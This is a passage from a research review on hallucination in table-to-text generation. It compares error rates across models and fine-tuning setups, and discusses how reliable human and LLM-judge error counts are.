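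Other evidence also points to gaps in the data. *Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation* prompted Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Phi-3 (14 billion) to write biographies of mathematicians from incomplete database entries. Most hallucinations occurred where information was missing, so the study added corrected versions of bad outputs to the prompt to show the models how to handle such cases. This may teach a model to stop at "an American" with little effort, but the biographies had no reference texts against which to measure the gain.

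The models also added details that the data did not specify. When a field had no unit, they supplied one, which is risky for wind speed because both metres per second and kilometres per hour are plausible. Kasner and Dušek therefore added units to the inputs. When they also tried including an example output in the prompt without its input, the models used names from the example in unrelated texts.

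### Newer models on the same inputs

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* tested newer models on Kasner and Dušek's inputs, with GPT-5.1 as the main judge. These are the average numbers of errors per output:

| Model | Wikidata | Hockey | Weather | Phones | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.27 | 0.59 | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
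| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, tuned on WebNLG | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 |
| Qwen3-32B, tuned on WebNLG | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on a larger model's outputs | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Across the five domains, the prompted Qwen3-8B averaged 1.3 errors per output, while the older open models averaged between 3.6 and 4.1 by GPT-4's count. The comparison is rough because the judges differ, but a drop of about two thirds is hard to attribute to that alone. The models are almost the same size, so size can't explain it either. Qwen3-8B was trained on far more text, and its developers had also improved the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. These results don't show how much each contributed.

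Within the Qwen3 family, going from 1.7 to 8 billion weights cut the average number of errors by 43%, and going from 8 to 32 billion cut it by another 23%. The second reduction came mainly from weather, phones and health charts, while Wikidata descriptions got slightly worse. The levelling off at 3–4 billion weights may therefore apply only to short inputs like those Mahapatra and colleagues used.

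Fine-tuning on WebNLG made the 32-billion-weight model worse in only one domain, phones. The study suggests that pretraining had already taught the model a lot about consumer devices, and that fine-tuning made this knowledge harder to use. If so, broad knowledge can lead a model to add facts that aren't in its input, but it can also help the model interpret that input, for example by recognising what a field in a specification means.

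Three people also checked 240 outputs. Their ranking of the systems agreed closely with GPT-5.1's (correlation above 0.90). They agreed well with each other on facts that contradicted the data, but much less on uncheckable statements. The counts of extrinsic errors, the kind pretraining is most likely to add, are therefore less certain.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 both date from spring 2025, so these rates probably overstate the errors of the strongest models at the end of 2026.

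### Do small models and rules still compete?

The 1.7-billion-weight model in the last row of the table made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 in every domain except weather. It was trained on descriptions that the fine-tuned 32-billion-weight model wrote for real inputs and for simplified or altered versions of them. Each domain had only 100 real inputs, none with a human-written reference. Using 500 real inputs without these versions gave worse results, so for a small dataset, varying the available inputs may be more useful than collecting a few hundred more.

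The small model takes little compute to run, but it still depends on large-scale pretraining because a much larger model generated all its training data. Fine-tuning the same small model on 40,000 WebNLG examples from other domains made it worse, raising its error count for weather from 6.10 to 16.66, whereas the same data improved the 32-billion-weight model in four of five domains.

*DCU-NLG-PBN at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task* (Lorandi and Belz, 2024) also reports that a fine-tuned open model could come close to the best closed models with considerably fewer resources. Its system was the Mistral-based one that came third in the GEM human ratings for added information on factual inputs.

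Rule-based systems remain competitive where the input has a fixed format. The rule-based generator in the 2025 WebNLG evaluation added fewer unsupported facts than a prompted Llama 3.3, and ratings of the purely rule-based GEM system hardly changed when the facts were false. But a rule-based system needs new rules for each new relation, and rules for choosing what matters in a long series of weather measurements are harder to write.

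Fine-tuning does not always make a larger model more faithful. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, the best model was LLaDA, which has 8 billion weights and fills in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. With five examples in the prompt instead of none, its BLEU score on ToTTo rose from 11.3 to 22.0, but an automatic score for whether the table supported the sentence fell from 0.78 to 0.52. In a manual check, 14 of 30 outputs were faithful with prompting alone, compared with 8 of 30 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. The fine-tuned model swapped one name for another in 12 of its 30 outputs.

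The samples are small, but a likely explanation is that the study kept only the highlighted cells of each table, without the page title. Parikh and colleagues found that 82 of 100 ToTTo sentences need the title, which often names the person the sentence is about. Without it, a clean reference becomes a divergent one, and a model that imitates it has to guess the name. In the study's example, the models identified the film *Kids in Love* but invented the actress who played Evelyn. Parikh and colleagues' model made the same kind of error without titles, writing that "harris" had played Tommy in the film *Pizza Bagel*. It named the right actor, Pillarella, when given the titles.

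### How reliable are the counts?

Error rates for fluent text depend heavily on who or what does the counting. In Kasner and Dušek's evaluation, people and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of the words as errors, but they marked the same words only about 6% of the time. Random marking at those rates would give an overlap of about 4.5%. They agreed more on how many errors a text had, and more still on which domains were hardest. These counts are useful for comparing systems or domains but are little help in judging a particular phrase.

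*Real-World Summarization* (2025) found a similar problem with short hotel descriptions. When two groups of people marked errors in the same texts, the passages they marked overlapped with an F-score of at most 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study concludes that language models are not yet reliable enough to replace human judges on this task.

To avoid judgement where possible, *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) has a language model translate each generated statement into a short Python program and runs it on the table. For a claim such as "most of the matches took place in May", the program can count the rows and return true or false. This works for numbers and comparisons, but the translation can be wrong, and the program can't check claims about things the table doesn't contain. *FreshTab* (2025) collects new tables for testing, so they cannot have been in a model's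 pretraining data, and uses human annotators to judge the statements models generate from them.

### Misreporting a table and guessing without one

Many published hallucination rates measure how often a model gives a wrong answer from memory rather than how often it makes grounding errors, and size and breadth affect the two differently. Hron, Culp and colleagues trained models with up to 1.6 billion weights from scratch on facts from a Google database for *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024). Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "track" and the name of a song. The model had to supply the object when given the subject and relation, and any answer that did not match the training data counted as a hallucination.

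For a fixed set of facts, larger models trained for longer made fewer errors. On the smallest set, which contained 1% of the database, the best model was wrong about 5% of the time on facts from its training data, or 1.5% when it always chose the most probable answer. But for a fixed model size, adding facts increased the error rate, because the model had more to memorise and each fact appeared only once in the data. On facts outside the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time.

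Hron and colleagues' models had no source to consult, so their results do not show that broader pretraining makes a model worse at describing tables. A table-to-text model only has to find the song's name in the table and copy it, and how well it remembers facts from training does not determine whether it copies from the right row.

A model that fills a gap in a table can make both kinds of error at once. The value it adds is a guess from memory, and its chance of being true depends on whether the pretraining text covered the subject and how well the model learned it. A large model may often be right about a famous person, but most people in a company's records are obscure, and it would have little more information about them than the models in this experiment had about facts they had never encountered.
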